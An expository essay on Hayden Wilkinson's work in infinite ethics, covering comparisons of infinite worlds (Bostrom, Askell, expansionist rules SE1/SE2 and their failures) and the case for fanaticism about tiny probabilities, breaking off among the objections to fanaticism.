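# Hayden Wilkinson on comparing infinite worlds and on fanaticism about tiny probabilities

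## The problem of infinite worlds, and what Bostrom and Askell found

Infinite ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with outcomes containing infinitely many lives. Its problems are most serious for theories that add up value. The best known is utilitarianism, which holds that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. Such theories also have a problem with small probabilities. If value has no upper limit, a tiny chance of enough value can outweigh any good that is certain, which philosophers call fanaticism. Hayden Wilkinson has worked on both problems. He took his PhD at the Australian National University in 2021, then joined the Global Priorities Institute at the University of Oxford, and is now a lecturer at the University of Western Australia.

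### One life or five

Wilkinson (2020) opens *Infinite aggregation* with a choice between saving one person from death and saving five others. Either way, infinitely many more people live worthwhile lives elsewhere in the universe. We can write 1 for a person who gets to enjoy the rest of their life and 0 for a person who dies now.

| | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h | everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
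| Save one | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Save five | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each row describes a world, meaning a complete history of what happens if you take that option. Both rows add up to the same infinity, so anyone who ranks worlds by their totals alone has no reason to prefer either. Yet saving the five is plainly better, since five people each gain as much as the one person loses.

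The problem also affects people who aren't utilitarians. Many people think that rights, promises and family ties matter as well as total value. But when no right or promise is at stake, as in a pure rescue, most of them would say that you should save the five because that outcome contains more good. Wilkinson calls any view with this feature minimally aggregative. In an infinite world, people who hold such a view lose their reason for saving the five, because the outcome does not contain more good.

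The problem matters in practice because physicists do not know that the universe is finite, and some of their leading models suggest it is infinite. Wilkinson cites two such models. In the flat-lambda model, the universe settles into a stable state and stays in it forever. In the inflationary view, space is infinite and contains infinitely many "bubble" universes beyond the horizon of this one. Both models predict that any small physical event with moral value, such as a brain enjoying some philosophy, happens infinitely many times. Amanda Askell (2018), in her New York University doctoral thesis *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, adds that data from the WMAP and Planck satellites fit a universe with zero curvature, which in standard cosmology is infinite unless space has an unusual topology.

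This falls well short of proof. The physics Wilkinson cites dates from 1983 to 2017, and he notes that physicists hesitate to speak of infinite quantities because no observation could confirm one. In a later paper, *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe*, he still judges an infinite universe likely on current physics, though the moral problem would arise even if the probability were much lower.

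### Bostrom on paralysis

Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, starts from a universe that contains both happiness and misery. He calls a world canonically infinite if, for some fixed amount ε above zero, it contains infinitely many things worth at least ε and infinitely many worth −ε or less. Humans can add or remove only a finite amount of value, which in the ordinary arithmetic of infinite quantities leaves both the infinite good and the infinite bad the same size. The net total has no definite value, because it depends on how the goods and bads are grouped. The sum climbs without limit if they are grouped as (k + k − k) + (k + k − k) + … and falls without limit if they are grouped as (k − k − k) + (k − k − k) + …, though both groupings use the same infinite collection of goods and bads.

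If the rightness of an act depends on total value, then in an infinite world every act is morally indifferent, including causing another holocaust or preventing one. Bostrom calls this infinitarian paralysis. He thinks no theory could survive it, and that it also threatens average utilitarianism and views that give extra weight to the worst off.

Doubts about the cosmology do not help much. People rarely know which world an act will bring about, so they choose between lotteries, which are options described by their possible outcomes and the probabilities of those outcomes. The standard way to rank lotteries is by expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If there is any positive probability that the world is canonically infinite, that possibility alone makes the expected value of every option infinite or undefined.

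Bostrom then tries to solve the problem by changing how to add up value, what to include in the sum, and how to choose an act once you have the sum. A good solution has to end the paralysis without distorting ordinary moral judgement or abandoning the ideas that led people to add up value in the first place.

An obvious alternative to comparing totals is to compare worlds location by location. A location is whatever a theory assigns value to, such as a person or a position in space and time, and the value at a single location is called local value. Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan, whose work Bostrom examines, take two worlds with the same locations and ask whether any finite set of locations can be enlarged until one world leads and keeps leading however much further you enlarge it. This test settles the rescue case in favour of saving the five, because once the set includes all six people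 whose lives are at stake, saving the five leads by four, whoever else you add.

The rule cannot rank two worlds when each is better than the other at infinitely many locations. For example, an immortal's days might be worth 3, 2, 3, 2, … in one world and 4, 0, 4, 0, … in another. The second world is better on odd-numbered days and the first on even-numbered days, so which world leads depends on which days are counted. Vallentyne and Kagan add up value inside ever larger regions of space or time and see which world leads, an approach now known as expansionism. In this example, the first world is ahead from the fourth day on.

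Bostrom has two main complaints about this. One is that it makes the arrangement of value matter. He pictures a hotel with infinitely many rooms, whose guests have well-being 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, … in room order. If the guests swap rooms, each keeping the same well-being, the pattern can become 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, …, which the rule ranks as a worse world although nobody is worse off.

His other complaint is that a ranking of worlds does not measure how much better one is than another, so it yields no expected values. It does allow some comparisons of lotteries. Under a principle called Stochastic Dominance, one lottery is better than another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely. But suppose one act is certain to bring about the middle of three infinite worlds, while another brings about the best with probability p and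 otherwise the worst. The second act is more likely to reach the top level but less likely to reach the middle level, so neither act dominates. How large p must be to make the gamble worthwhile depends on how much better each world is than the next, which the ranking does not measure.

Hyperreal numbers supply the missing measure. They extend the ordinary numbers with infinitely large and infinitely small ones that obey the usual rules of arithmetic, so that ω + 1, for instance, is larger than the infinite number ω. Mathematicians can write each of them as an endless sequence of ordinary numbers. Copying a world's local values straight into the sequence achieves nothing, because sequences that differ in only finitely many places count as the same number. Bostrom enters running totals instead:

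- local values 1, 1, 1, 1, … become (1, 2, 3, 4, …), which is ω
- local values 1, 3, 1, 1, … become (1, 4, 5, 6, …), which is ω + 2
- local values 1, 4, 1, 1, … become (1, 5, 6, 7, …), which is ω + 3

A finite improvement now increases the total, and we can also compare gambles by their expected values. If one act guarantees ω + 2, and another yields ω with probability p and ω + 3 otherwise, the second has an expected value of ω + 3(1 − p), so it is better exactly when p is below one third.

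Bostrom rates this the most powerful of the repairs that change only the method of adding, but its results can depend on an arbitrary choice. Sometimes one sequence is larger than another at infinitely many places and smaller at infinitely many others. Which number counts as larger then depends on a mathematical device called an ultrafilter, and there are many ultrafilters to choose from. For example, one world's values might all be zero, while another's repeat 1, −2, 1 forever. The second world's running totals cycle through 1, −1 and 0, so it comes out better than the first, worse, or exactly as good, depending on the ultrafilter. It is hard to see what moral reason there could be for choosing one ultrafilter over another. Even with the ultrafilter fixed, rearranging infinitely many values can change a world's worth, just as in the hotel.

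Other repairs limit what goes into the sum. Discounting value by its distance from the agent, in space as well as time, can keep a total finite. But it gives strangers less weight the farther away they are, and it fails if local values grow with distance faster than the discount reduces them. Counting only the effects that an agent causes looks more promising, because no effect can travel faster than light and Bostrom reads cosmology as implying that an agent can affect only finitely many lives. Askell is less sure, because on some inflationary models the region that present acts can affect may contain infinitely many people. A reasonable person must also allow some chance that the physics is wrong, and any such chance makes the expected value undefined again.

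The remaining question is which rule to use for choosing between acts. One could rank acts by their chance of securing infinite good minus their chance of infinite bad, with finite value as a tie-breaker, but then even the smallest chance of an infinite outcome overrides everything else. One could instead ignore all infinite possibilities, a policy Bostrom calls "infinity shades". He imagines a research council with two applications from physicists. The slightly stronger one explores a theory on which the universe is infinite, and the weaker one explores a theory on which it is finite. A council that ignores infinite possibilities disregards the cases in which the stronger group turns out to be right, so it funds the weaker group. A third option is to treat all your exact duplicates across the universe as a single agent, whose acts affect infinitely many lives. The total value is still undefined,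 so this works only alongside some other measure, such as the average value per unit of space and time.

Combining repairs helps a little, but Bostrom concludes that "all the cures we have examined have serious side effects", and that a patched theory is tolerable only if we assume that the cases it gets wrong rarely come up. He doesn't say we should abandon theories that add up value, because that depends on how bad the alternatives are. He thinks theories that also forbid acts such as killing and lying do slightly better, because the prohibitions rule out some terrible acts however the values add up.

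### Persons or positions

Much of Bostrom's case is that these repairs make arrangement matter. How serious this objection is depends on what the locations are, which Wilkinson and Askell disagree about.

Comparing local values across worlds requires matching the locations in one world with those in the other. When the locations are persons, this means finding the same person in both worlds. To match positions, Wilkinson uses the history that all of an agent's options share up to the moment of choice. Every later position can be identified by its distances from events in that history. For example, the spot a metre in front of you, one second from now, is the same spot whatever you do.

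Given this matching, one very modest principle is Pareto over persons. If every person has at least as much value in one world as in another, and some have more, the first world is better. If everyone has exactly the same value in both, the worlds are equally good. Pareto over positions is the same principle applied to positions in space and time instead of persons. When the same finite population occupies the same finite set of positions, the two principles cannot conflict, because both are consistent with ranking worlds by total value.

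They can in infinite worlds, as Wilkinson shows with a case he calls The Shuffle. Infinitely many people have turned up to a line-dancing event. You can run either of two dances, and in each, some places in the line are more pleasant than others.

| Place in line | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dance: dancer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
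| First dance: value | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second dance: dancer | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 5 |
| Second dance: value | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first dance is at least as good as the second at every place, and better at places 3, 7, 11 and so on, so it is better by Pareto over positions. But every odd-numbered dancer gets 1 in both dances and every even-numbered dancer gets 0 in both, so the dances are equally good by Pareto over persons. The second dance just spreads the happy dancers more thinly. The two principles conflict, so no theory can include both.

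### Firing Line

Wilkinson decides against siding with the dancers, though he admits the appeal of doing so, since none of them has any stake in which dance you pick. His reason is a result of Askell's, which he adapts in a case called Firing Line. An infinite line of people stands before you, and you must let either every second person die (W1) or every fifth (W2). The survivors all have equally pleasant lives. Nearly everyone would choose W2. Yet given Pareto over persons and a few further assumptions, W1 and W2 are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

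One of the assumptions is transitivity, which means that if one world is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. Another is that if two pairs of worlds differ only in which particular people fill which roles, the same ranking must hold in both pairs. It may matter that the same person exists in both worlds of a pair, but it cannot matter that this person is Barack Obama rather than somebody exactly like him. The proof also assumes that a person could stand somewhere else in the line and still be the same person.

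Two more worlds, W3 and W4, have the same people in a different order. The people at places 2, 4, 6, 8, 12 and so on (the even numbers that are not multiples of ten) swap places, one for one, with the people at 5, 25, 45, 65, 85 and so on. Everyone else stays put. W3 applies the pattern of W1 to the new line, so whoever now stands at an even place dies. W4 applies the pattern of W2 to the same new line. Each person keeps their old number in the table.

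| Persons | W1 | W2 | W3 | W4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 7, 9, 11, … | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10, 20, 30, … | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, … | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5, 25, 45, … | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 15, 35, 55, … | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

W3 and W2 differ only in the bottom row, where W3 is better, so by Pareto over persons W3 is better than W2. W1 and W4 also differ only in that row, and W1 is better than W4. The pair W3 and W4 matches the pair W1 and W2 except in who stands where, so if W2 is at least as good as W1, W4 must be at least as good as W3. W3 would then be better than W2, which is at least as good as W1, which is better than W4, which is at least as good as W3. Transitivity rules this out, so W2 is not at least as good as W1.

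The reverse direction needs a different swap. The people at 5, 15, 25 and so on trade places with those at 2, 6, 12, 16 and so on, while those at 4, 8, 14, 18 and so on stay in place. This gives W5, where the person at every second place dies, and W6, where the person at every fifth place dies. Persons 4, 8, 14, 18 and so on are worse off in W5 than in W2 and better off in W6 than in W1, and everyone else fares the same within each pair. If W1 were at least as good as W2, then W5 would be at least as good as W6. That would produce another cycle, in which W6 is better than W1, which is at least as good as W2, which is better than W5, which is at least as good as W6. So W1 is not at least as good as W2 either.

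The problem can remain even when one option seems much worse than the other. The same reasoning applies to a choice between every second person dying and every ninety-ninth person dying. It does not apply to a choice between every second and every fourth, because everyone at a fourth place is also at a second place, so Pareto over persons settles the matter directly. The problem arises whenever two infinite groups with different levels of well-being in one world swap levels in the other, and everyone else is unaffected. Askell proves similar results for worlds that have only some people in common, or none at all. Cases like these may be ordinary if present choices affect an endless future.

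### Askell's choice

Askell considers rejecting each assumption and finds serious drawbacks every time. Some philosophers think that a person's parentage is essential to them, so that Bill Clinton could not have been his own father's father. If so, some rearrangements of people are impossible. She replies that a rearrangement only has to be free of contradiction, because a morally irrelevant relation should not exempt two worlds from the argument. In any case, Firing Line only requires people to stand in different places.

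Askell also considers a more radical response, drawn from Derek Parfit's work on personal identity, which treats experiences as the locations of value, regardless of whose they are. On this view, a world where everyone lives for one good day is not necessarily worse than a world where the same people each live for 100,000 good days, provided both contain infinitely many such days. The view also makes worlds harder to compare, because a Pareto principle for experiences ranks even fewer of them, and without such a principle there is no obvious way to rank most of them.

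Accepting incomparability also has a drawback, as Askell acknowledges. In one of her cases, there is a 0.9 probability that an act will cure fifty sick people whom the alternative would leave sick. There is a 0.1 probability that the two acts will instead benefit different infinite groups, with incomparable results. She uses principles about permissible action that resemble the assumptions above, plus a ban on risking harm to infinitely many people with no chance of benefiting infinitely many. From these she shows that it cannot be permissible to cure the fifty but wrong to leave them sick, a result she calls "a kind of moral nihilism".

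Wilkinson concludes from Firing Line that we must reject Pareto over persons. Askell keeps it and accepts that most infinite worlds are incomparable. She illustrates her reason with two archipelagos, Balmy and Blustery, each with infinitely many islands and four people on every island. The same people live in both, but on different islands. Three of the four people on each Balmy island are happy, compared with only one on each Blustery island. Yet nobody is happier in Balmy than in Blustery, and infinitely many people who are miserable in Balmy are happy in Blustery. Preferring Balmy would mean putting locations ahead of people. "Ethics is concerned with the wellbeing of people," she writes, and not particularly with the pattern of well-being across space and time.

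## Wilkinson's rule for comparing infinite worlds

Wilkinson rejects Pareto over persons because of Firing Line. This lets him keep Pareto over positions and say that it is worse for every second person to die than for every fifth. His rule still agrees with Pareto over persons when only finitely many people change places between two worlds.

### Is this still impartial?

Wilkinson's view takes into account where value is located, which may seem biased. He replies that it satisfies Finite Anonymity, the principle that exchanging the values of finitely many locations leaves a world equally good. If you can give the same benefit to either a million people nearby or a million equally well-off people in a distant galaxy, you should be indifferent. Discounting value by distance violates this principle.

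Anyone who accepts a Pareto principle of either kind, including Askell, must reject a critic's demand for indifference to infinite rearrangements as well. Suppose the same people stand in the same places in two worlds, with local values 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … in the first and 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, … in the second. Rearranging infinitely many values turns either list into the other, so the critic would have to call the worlds equally good. But the first world is better for infinitely many people and worse for nobody.

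Impartiality only requires us to treat groups of beneficiaries alike when they are the same size, and there are several ways to measure the size of an infinite group. Mathematicians usually count two sets as equally large if they can pair off the members, which makes the even numbers as numerous as all the whole numbers. Wilkinson prefers density, which is how often you come across members of the group as you move outwards. By density, there are half as many even numbers as whole numbers. Density suits positions better than persons, because positions can't move, while a group of people would change size by this measure if its members spread out.

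So the view favours no particular place or person. But Askell's objection about her archipelagos still applies, because the view can rank one world above another even when nobody is better off in the higher-ranked world.

### A ranking with gaps

Wilkinson doesn't try to rank every pair of infinite worlds. William Zame and Luc Lauwers proved that no explicit rule can define a ranking that is transitive, covers every pair, and satisfies both Pareto and Finite Anonymity, although such rankings exist in the abstract. This holds for both persons and positions, even if every local value is 0 or 1. Wilkinson would rather leave some pairs unranked than give up any of the other conditions.

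Wilkinson insists on what he calls minimal completeness: for any choice that a real agent will face, the theory must be able to compare the resulting worlds. He accepts a theory that can't compare some contrived worlds, but considers it a serious failing if the theory can't compare the outcomes of an ordinary decision. Nobody could prove that a theory meets this standard, though a single realistic counterexample would show that it doesn't.

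His first rule, SE1, adapts Vallentyne and Kagan's expansionism. It uses a four-dimensional sphere centred on any chosen point in space and time. The square of the distance from that point is the square of the distance in space plus the square of the distance in time. The running difference between worlds A and B is the sum, over every location inside the sphere, of its value in A minus its value in B. This sum changes as the sphere grows.

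World A is better if, from every starting point, there is some radius beyond which the running difference is always positive. The worlds are equally good if, from every starting point, it eventually stays at zero. Anything the worlds have in common cancels out. SE1 gives the expected verdicts in the rescue case and in Firing Line, but Wilkinson describes three fairly ordinary cases where it gives none:

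- **Christmas.** A family celebrates Christmas at the same house every year, forever. If one generation moves, all later Christmases take place at the new address, at the same times and with the same joy. A sphere that starts at the old address always reaches the old house slightly before the new one, so the running difference keeps dipping below zero and returning. From the new address it keeps rising above zero and returning.
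- **Public Holiday.** A queen founds an annual holiday that will last forever and must choose between two dates half a year apart. The later date makes the first holiday slightly better, by 0.01, and changes nothing else. The running difference switches sign every six months.
- **Writing or Netflix.** Rita can finish an ethics paper or watch television. The paper will lead a policymaker to fund aid that saves *k* lives. But saving those people also changes who meets whom and which children are conceived, with effects that continue forever.

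Wilkinson models Rita's later effects as one random difference per unit of time, each independent of the others and as likely to be good as bad. The running difference starts at *k* and then follows a random walk, which returns to zero again and again with probability 1, however large *k* is, so neither world stays ahead permanently. The philosopher Christian Tarsney brought this case to Wilkinson's attention. It matters most in practice because even helping someone across a road delays a few drivers, and so may change which children they later conceive.

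### Adding up the leads

SE2 takes account of how large each lead is and how long it lasts. If you plot the running difference against the radius of the sphere, SE2 adds up the area between the curve and zero, with areas below zero counting as negative. Let *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃, … be the distances from the starting point at which the worlds differ, and let *D*(*r*) be the running difference within distance *r*. The total area is

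(*r*₂ − *r*₁) × *D*(*r*₁) + (*r*₃ − *r*₂) × *D*(*r*₂) + (*r*₄ − *r*₃) × *D*(*r*₃) + …

World A is better if this sum grows without limit from every starting point. The worlds are equally good if the sum stays between fixed bounds from every starting point. Wilkinson found that ranking one world above another because the sum favours it from a single starting point makes the ranking intransitive.

In Public Holiday, the later date compares with the earlier one as follows, starting from the first early holiday:

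| Years | 0 to ½ | ½ to 1 | 1 to 1½ | 1½ to 2 | 2 to 2½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running difference | −1 | +0.01 | −0.99 | +0.01 | −0.99 |
| Area added | −0.5 | +0.005 | −0.495 | +0.005 | −0.495 |

After the first year, the total falls by 0.49 every year without limit, so the rule favours the earlier date. The rule treats half a year's delay to an endless series as the loss of half a holiday, which outweighs the gain of 0.01. A delay of less than a hundredth of a year, about three and a half days, would be worth it. Wilkinson admits that the verdict may be counterintuitive. He defends it by considering a full year's delay, which would remove the first holiday and slightly improve the next one. That is clearly worse, so it makes sense that the half-year delay is also worse.

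Wilkinson says that SE2 settles the other two cases as well, but the calculations don't bear him out.

In Christmas, he says that the intervals between reaching the old house and reaching the new one shrink fast enough to have a finite total, which would make the two worlds equally good. But their total is infinite. Suppose the family moves a distance *d*. From the old address, the Christmas of year *n* is at distance *n* if it happens at the old house and √(*n*² + *d*²) if it happens at the new one, a gap of about *d*²/(2*n*). The sum of these gaps over all years is about *d*²/2 times 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, which grows without limit. The area therefore falls without limit from the old address and, by symmetry, rises without limit from the new one. Because the two starting points give opposite results, SE2 yields no comparison between the worlds, however short the move.

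Measuring distance with cubes in place of squares would help, because the gaps would then shrink like 1/*n*² and their total would be finite. Wilkinson says that such measures give the same verdicts in his cases, but they don't here. He chooses squares because a region of fixed distance keeps its shape under rotation only with squares. Using cubes to solve the problem with Christmas would make the moral verdict depend on a choice of formula that is hard to justify on moral grounds.

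The difficulty in Writing or Netflix is more serious. Wilkinson relies on a result that the probability of the area under a random walk lying within any fixed bounds approaches zero as the walk continues. He infers that the area must go to plus or minus infinity, and therefore that one of Rita's worlds must be better. But the result only shows that the area is probably far from zero at any given late stage. It can still be hugely positive at one stage and hugely negative at a later one.

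Mathematicians have studied how long such an area keeps its sign. Vysotsky (2011), in *Positivity of integrated random walks*, reports Yakov Sinai's theorem for walks that move one step up or down at a time. The probability that the area stays positive for *N* steps falls slowly to zero, in proportion to *N* to the power −¼, so sixteen times as many steps roughly halves it. Amir Dembo and Fuchang Gao proved an upper bound that shrinks at the same rate for every walk whose steps have mean zero and finite variance.

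The sign keeps changing for Sinai's walks because the areas between successive returns to zero are independent, and each is as likely to be positive as negative. The total area at those returns is therefore itself a symmetric random walk, which rises above every limit and falls below every limit infinitely often. Rita's head start of *k* makes no difference once the original walk has returned to zero. So SE2 almost certainly cannot compare her two worlds.

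Wilkinson's later papers keep the original claims. In *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe* (2022), he restates SE2 unchanged and again says that it ranks shifted series of events as equally good. In the manuscript *Chaos, add infinitum*, he returns to random effects and argues that existing proposals leave infinite worlds with chaotic differences incomparable, and that overcoming this means accepting "some peculiar implications about how aggregation works".

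This weakens his case for choosing positions over persons, which rested on being able to rank the options in ordinary decisions. Some of the advantage remains, because even SE1 can rank worlds like those in Firing Line when random effects are present. One option there adds more value per unit of distance forever, so its lead grows in proportion to the distance, whereas a random walk typically strays only in proportion to the square root of the distance. The acts that SE1 and SE2 fail to rank are those with a finite predictable benefit, such as saving *k* lives.

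### Distances that depend on the observer

Special relativity poses another problem for both rules. They require a fixed distance between events, but observers who move relative to each other disagree about lengths and durations. If their relative speed is four-fifths of the speed of light, each measures the other's clock taking five seconds to count three seconds.

Wilkinson imagines a planet called Erid, where identical happy lives begin at regular intervals forever. If you visit, your spacecraft leaves the planet drifting slightly, without making anyone's life better or worse. To an observer at rest relative to the undisturbed planet, the drifting planet's lives lie farther from any starting point, so an expanding sphere reaches them later and SE1 ranks the undisturbed world higher. An observer moving with the drifting planet gets the opposite ranking, and no experiment can show which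 observer is at rest. If the ranking depended on the agent's speed, you could make an outcome better just by accelerating. If a ranking instead required all observers to agree, SE1 would give no ranking of the two worlds.

The philosopher Frank Arntzenius, who also defends a form of expansionism, suggested using the spacetime interval instead. Its square is the square of the distance in space minus the square of the distance in time, in units that set the speed of light to 1. All observers agree on the interval. But the points within a small interval of the starting point extend endlessly along the paths of light rays, so the region they form can contain infinite value.

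Wilkinson's solution relies on the fact that an act can change only what light or something slower could reach from the agent. If the starting point lies in the agent's past, each region overlaps that reachable future in only a finite volume, which he assumes can hold only finite value. His relativistic rule, RSE, says that world A is better than world B if A eventually stays ahead of B from at least one starting point that gives finite sums, and B does not eventually stay ahead of A from any such point. The worlds are equally good if they eventually stay tied from at least one starting point and neither eventually stays ahead from any other. He admits that this version can produce intransitive rankings, and says that adding up areas, as SE2 does, would fix this. He expects a similar rule to work in most of the curved spacetimes of general relativity, though he calls this partly speculative.

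His main example is a choice between sending an endless series of valuable events off to the left or to the right at the speed of light. RSE should rank these as equally good, and he says that no starting point favours either, but simple arithmetic suggests otherwise. Suppose one event happens each year, and start one year before the choice and half a light-year to the right. Ignoring its sign, the squared interval to the *n*th event is *n* + 0.75 on the left and 3*n* + 0.75 on the right. The expanding region therefore takes in the left-hand events about three times as fast, and the left-hand world stays ahead permanently. Starting half a light-year to the left gives the opposite result, so RSE doesn't rank the two worlds. Adding up areas doesn't help, because the areas also grow without limit in opposite directions.

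### Lotteries over infinite worlds

A ranking of worlds doesn't settle how to compare lotteries over worlds, a problem Bostrom raised. In *Infinite aggregation and risk* (2020), Wilkinson examines a method that Arntzenius, Bostrom and Christopher Meacham each proposed in some form. The method is to calculate each lottery's expected value at each location, treat those values as if they made up a single world, and compare the resulting worlds.

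He argues against it with a case he calls Egregious Energy. A new fuel will bring a period of benefit, followed by pollution that harms people forever. The longer it takes to get the fuel working, the more people benefit. If the fuel isn't used, every location has value 0. Using it leads to one of an endless list of worlds. The first four are shown below, where each column gives the value at every location in one group of locations.

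| | Probability | Location 1 | Locations 2–3 | Locations 4–7 | Locations 8–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 1/2 | 2 | −1/2 | −1/4 | −1/8 |
| World 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 2 | −1/4 | −1/8 |
| World 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1/8 |
| World 4 | 1/16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Expected value | | 1 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/64 |

Every location has a positive expected value, so using the fuel is better by the location-by-location method. But in every world, infinitely many groups of locations come after the benefit, and each group loses 1 in total. Every possible result of using the fuel is therefore infinitely worse than leaving it alone.

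Defenders of the method can reply that using the fuel improves every person's prospects. Wilkinson answers that the point of a decision theory is to help us get what we care about, and here the method recommends an option that is certain to turn out worse. He also shows that the method treats equally good worlds differently. In World 1, the values at the first seven locations add up to zero, so replacing them with zeros leaves the world exactly as good. If we cancel the benefits in every other world in the same way, no location has a positive expected value, and the method now rejects the fuel.

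His alternative is to choose one world as a baseline, sum each world's differences from it, and only then weight those sums by probability. For example, one option might guarantee 1 everywhere, while another gives an even chance of 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, … or 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, …. If the gamble's worse outcome is the baseline, the sure option is worth 2 and the gamble is worth ½ × 5 + ½ × 0 = 2.5, so the gamble is better. In Egregious Energy, every world that the fuel might bring about is infinitely far below the baseline of leaving it alone, so using the fuel is worse under this rule.

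When the differences between worlds are infinite, Wilkinson compares their sizes. For example, one option might guarantee a world of 1, 0, 1, 0, …, while another gives an even chance of 3 everywhere or 0 everywhere. Compared with the guaranteed world, the gamble could gain 2, 3, 2, 3, … or lose 1, 0, 1, 0, …. The gamble is better because the two outcomes are equally likely and the possible gain is more than twice as large as the possible loss. Bostrom found that expansionist rankings lack information about how much better one world is than another, and Wilkinson's comparison supplies some of this information.

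The method uses a ranking of worlds to compare the steps, so it is only as good as that ranking. Wilkinson says that the method and SE2 together cover almost every realistic decision, but that depends on whether SE2 can compare worlds with random effects.

### When we can ignore the rest of the universe

Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, offer a way round this problem that doesn't require comparing complete worlds. Their subject is longtermism, the view that the value of present acts depends mainly on their effects on the far future. To compare two options, they start with the probability, under each option, that a given level of value occurs at a given location. They subtract the second option's probability from the first's, multiply the difference by the value, and add up the results for all locations and levels of value. The first option is better if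 the sum is positive, provided that the order of adding doesn't matter.

Any location with the same probabilities under both options can be ignored. Suppose the probabilities differ at only three locations, where the expected values add up to 3 under one option and 2 under the other. The option with 3 is better, whatever may happen at the infinitely many other locations. The same reasoning can settle Rita's choice. If she has no evidence that writing or watching television makes any particular distant event more likely, she can ignore those events and compare the options by the *k* lives alone. This is in tension with Wilkinson's view that the ranking of lotteries depends on the ranking of worlds, because Rita's possible worlds may have no ranking.

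How often people can reason this way depends on what they can predictably affect. Life as we know it will probably end when the universe runs out of usable energy, which would support Bostrom's view that people can affect only finitely many lives. On some cosmological models, random fluctuations will keep producing conscious brains forever after that. Present acts might change which brains appear, but nobody can predict how, so these brains don't affect the comparison either.

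Other possibilities do affect the comparison. Future people might create new universes, or run infinitely many computations that simulate minds. An act that makes humanity's survival slightly more likely would then change the prospects of infinitely many possible people. Some of these cases are easy to judge. Raising the chance that infinitely many good lives exist from 0.50 to 0.51 is an improvement, and on theories that rank options by expected value, it outweighs any finite loss. But other infinite effects have no clear ranking, even intuitively, and Tarsney and Wilkinson allow that the options may then be incomparable. Choices that affect humanity's long-term survival are among those most likely to raise this problem.

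## Fanaticism: its meaning, the case against it and two arguments for it

If we rank options by expected value, even a one-in-a-trillion rise in the chance of infinitely many good lives outweighs any finite loss. Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) discusses whether we should accept such conclusions, beginning with a case he calls Dyson's Wager.

You have $2,000 to give to charity. One charity hands out bednets against malaria, and your money is certain to save one more life. The other does speculative research into the physicist Freeman Dyson's proposal to compute with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, positronium computers might run human minds living blissful lives forever. The universe probably doesn't have that structure, but there is a minute chance that your donation will bring about infinitely many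 such lives.

The research has the higher expected value, even if its chance of success is only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ and the bednets would save a billion lives instead of one. Wilkinson admits that choosing the research goes against his own intuition.

### What the word means

The wager involves infinite value, but Fanaticism, as Wilkinson defines it, needs only finite amounts. It concerns two lotteries:

- **Safe:** value *v* for certain.
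- **Risky:** value *V* with probability ε, and value 0 otherwise.

Fanaticism is the claim that for every probability ε above zero and every finite value *v*, some finite *V* is large enough to make a risky lottery, which yields *V* with probability ε and otherwise nothing, better than a safe one that yields *v* for certain. If ε is one in a billion and the safe lottery saves one life, expected value theory ranks the risky lottery higher once *V* exceeds a billion lives. Someone more cautious could require a much larger *V* and still accept Fanaticism, as long as some finite number is enough.

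The numbers represent only differences in value, so 0 can stand for a world full of happy people. Wilkinson assumes totalism, the view that a world is as good as the total value of the lives in it, though he thinks similar cases arise on most other views.

Given Stochastic Dominance, Fanaticism also applies to Dyson's Wager. Suppose, as Fanaticism implies, that a chance ε of *V* extra lives is better than saving one life for certain. If we replace the *V* lives with infinitely many and change nothing else, Stochastic Dominance implies that the new lottery is better still. By transitivity, it is also better than saving one life for certain. Anyone who accepts Stochastic Dominance and transitivity but prefers the bednets must therefore reject Fanaticism.

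Earlier writers used the word more narrowly. Bostrom's "fanaticism problem" arises when infinite goods take absolute priority, so that you should raise the chance of one by 0.00000000000001% even if doing so is certain to wipe out a million human species. Beckstead (2013), in his doctoral thesis, also kept "fanaticism" for infinite goods and used "recklessness" for something close to Wilkinson's Fanaticism. He illustrated the difference with a shop run by God, where the labels on the goods have faded. A reckless customer who sees a gamble on extra years of life asks how many zeros the number of years has, while a fanatic buys the chance of living forever without asking how small the chance is.

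Wilkinson cites Bostrom, Beckstead and Askell as philosophers who count such verdicts against a moral theory. But Beckstead also argues that no moral theory deals plausibly with tiny probabilities of enormous value, and that avoiding recklessness has drawbacks too.

The few who accept fanatical verdicts, such as Blaise Pascal, have mostly done so because expected value theory requires it. In a forum post about an earlier draft, *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that's a good thing*, Wilkinson says he suspects that even they see these verdicts as "unfortunate skeletons in the closet". He therefore looks for arguments that should persuade people who reject expected value theory.

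### Three objections

Many people think Fanaticism is too counterintuitive to be true. Wilkinson replies that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one study he cites, jurors were as ready to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, many people rated an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In a third, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

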